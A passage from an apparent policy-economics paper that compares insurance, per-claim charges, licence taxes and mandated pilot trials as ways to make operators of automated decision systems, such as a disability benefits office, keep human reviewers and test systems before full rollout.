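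Some insurers now sell AI cover separately. A policy launched at Lloyd's of London in 2025 with the start-up Armilla pays for losses when an AI tool performs worse than initially expected. That suits a chatbot whose answers get worse over time, but the disability office's system refused people with one illness from its first day, so its performance never declined.

Insurers seldom publish how they set these premiums, so it is hard to know whether an operator that keeps a fallback pays less. In theory it should, but only for losses that the operator would otherwise have to pay. Practised reviewers cut the office's own expected cost by £500,000 over five years, so an insurer covering that cost could offer a discount of about that much. This is less than a third of what their practice costs. If the law also made the office liable for claimants' losses, the discount could more than pay for the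 practice.

Weil and Arnold (2025) make the general point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability. British government departments also generally don't buy commercial insurance, because the state can absorb the losses itself, so no insurer would ask the office about its reviewers.

### Charging for each automated task

A charge works even when no victim sues. The tax in the Layoff Trap model makes firms pay for their rivals' lost sales, but a charge for reversal should depend on whether anyone could still do the work. At the disability office, about 640 claims a week have no fallback because the ten reviewers could not decide them. Over five years, that is about 166,000 claims, with an expected loss to claimants of £4.8 million. A charge covering that loss would be about £29 for each claim without a fallback, or £960,000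 a year.

An office that kept enough practised reviewers would pay nothing, while one that dismissed them could avoid the charge only by cheating, for example by having a clerk approve the system's decisions without reading them. The government should therefore test staff by having them decide claims for a few days without the system, instead of counting approvals. Automated decisions are easier to count because the system can log each one, though an operator might try to record several as one.

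The office saves £50 a claim, so it would probably still automate with a £29 charge. A service that saved only £20 a claim would not, even if its system were excellent. If tests showed that the chance of withdrawal was 2% instead of 20%, the right charge would be £2.90, and a £29 charge would block useful automation. The charge would have to fall as evidence of safety accumulated, much as a bond does.

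### When the vendor is more optimistic than the regulator

Guerreiro and colleagues show why charges can still fail. Their model taxes each licence that an AI developer sells, and the difficulty comes from disagreement about risk. With *N* households, *μ* licences sold and *φ*² as the harm each licence does to each household, a tax equal to the actual harm looks different to the two sides:

$$E^d[T]=N\,E^d[\varphi^2]\,\mu\;<\;N\,E^s[\varphi^2]\,\mu=E^s[T].$$

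If the developer and society expect the same harm, the tax leads the developer to the right decision. A developer who expects less harm than society does will also expect a smaller tax bill, and so release too much.

The regulator could instead set the tax in advance, using its own estimate. But the right rate for a trial release also depends on what the developer believes, and a developer that knows this will pretend to be pessimistic in order to pay less. The regulator ends up charging everyone the same rate, which makes some trials too large and others too small. Suppose a trial covering a share *x* of the population has a √*x* chance of revealing the harm. The best size is then (Λ/2)², where Λ is the value of what the trial might teach, relative to the expected harm of adding a user. If Λ is 0.4 for society but 0.8 for a developer, the developer will run the trial on 16% of people when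 4% would be best for society.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a rule instead of a price. The regulator requires a limited trial of a risky system, then approves or forbids wider release after seeing the results. In the model, this rule gives the best outcome without anyone needing to know what the developer believes. It also works when a developer can't pay for more harm than its sales revenue covers, a limit that makes a tax on actual damage ineffective.

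Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by society's beliefs, so their rule delays a useful product unnecessarily if the developers turn out to be right. They also accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two sides mostly agree. Their rule assumes that a trial can be undone, but if an office dismissed its reviewers during the trial, the regulator would have little left to decide.

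### Getting the buyer to run the pilot

In the earlier example, the public agency chose to buy a system at once because that was worth £12.8 million to it, compared with £10.2 million for a pilot. To change that decision, an instrument has to make buying at once at least £2.6 million less attractive. If the chance of failure is 30%, as the agency estimated, the four instruments would have to do the following.

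| Instrument | What would make the agency choose the pilot |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | Forfeiting more than £8.7 million if the system fails |
| Liability | Paying more than 27% of other people's £32 million in losses |
| Insurance | A premium at least £2.6 million lower for a tested system |
| Charge | More than £2.6 million on the first year of untested automation |

A guarantee can therefore change the decision even if it falls far short of compensating everyone. Changing the decision through liability is harder. Under the EU's directive, someone would have to pay 27% of the losses only if injury or other covered damage made up more than a quarter of them and nearly every victim claimed and won.

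An optimistic agency is harder to influence. If it thinks the chance of failure is only 5%, it would have to expect to forfeit more than £92 million to be deterred. That is nearly three times what other people would actually lose, so making it pay for all the harm would not be enough. A charge or premium depends less on the agency's opinion, because someone else estimates the risk and the agency pays in advance. A charge of just over £5 million on the first year of untested automation would deter even an agency certain of success, and would be well below the £9.6 million that other people could expect to lose.

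A charge that ends when the system passes a test is the most likely of the four options to get the pilot run. A guarantee alongside it would compensate people if the system fails later. For a public agency, a minister could order the pilot instead. Where people are already waiting, the harm from a year's delay can outweigh the pilot's benefits, so whoever sets the charge or orders the pilot has to take those people into account.
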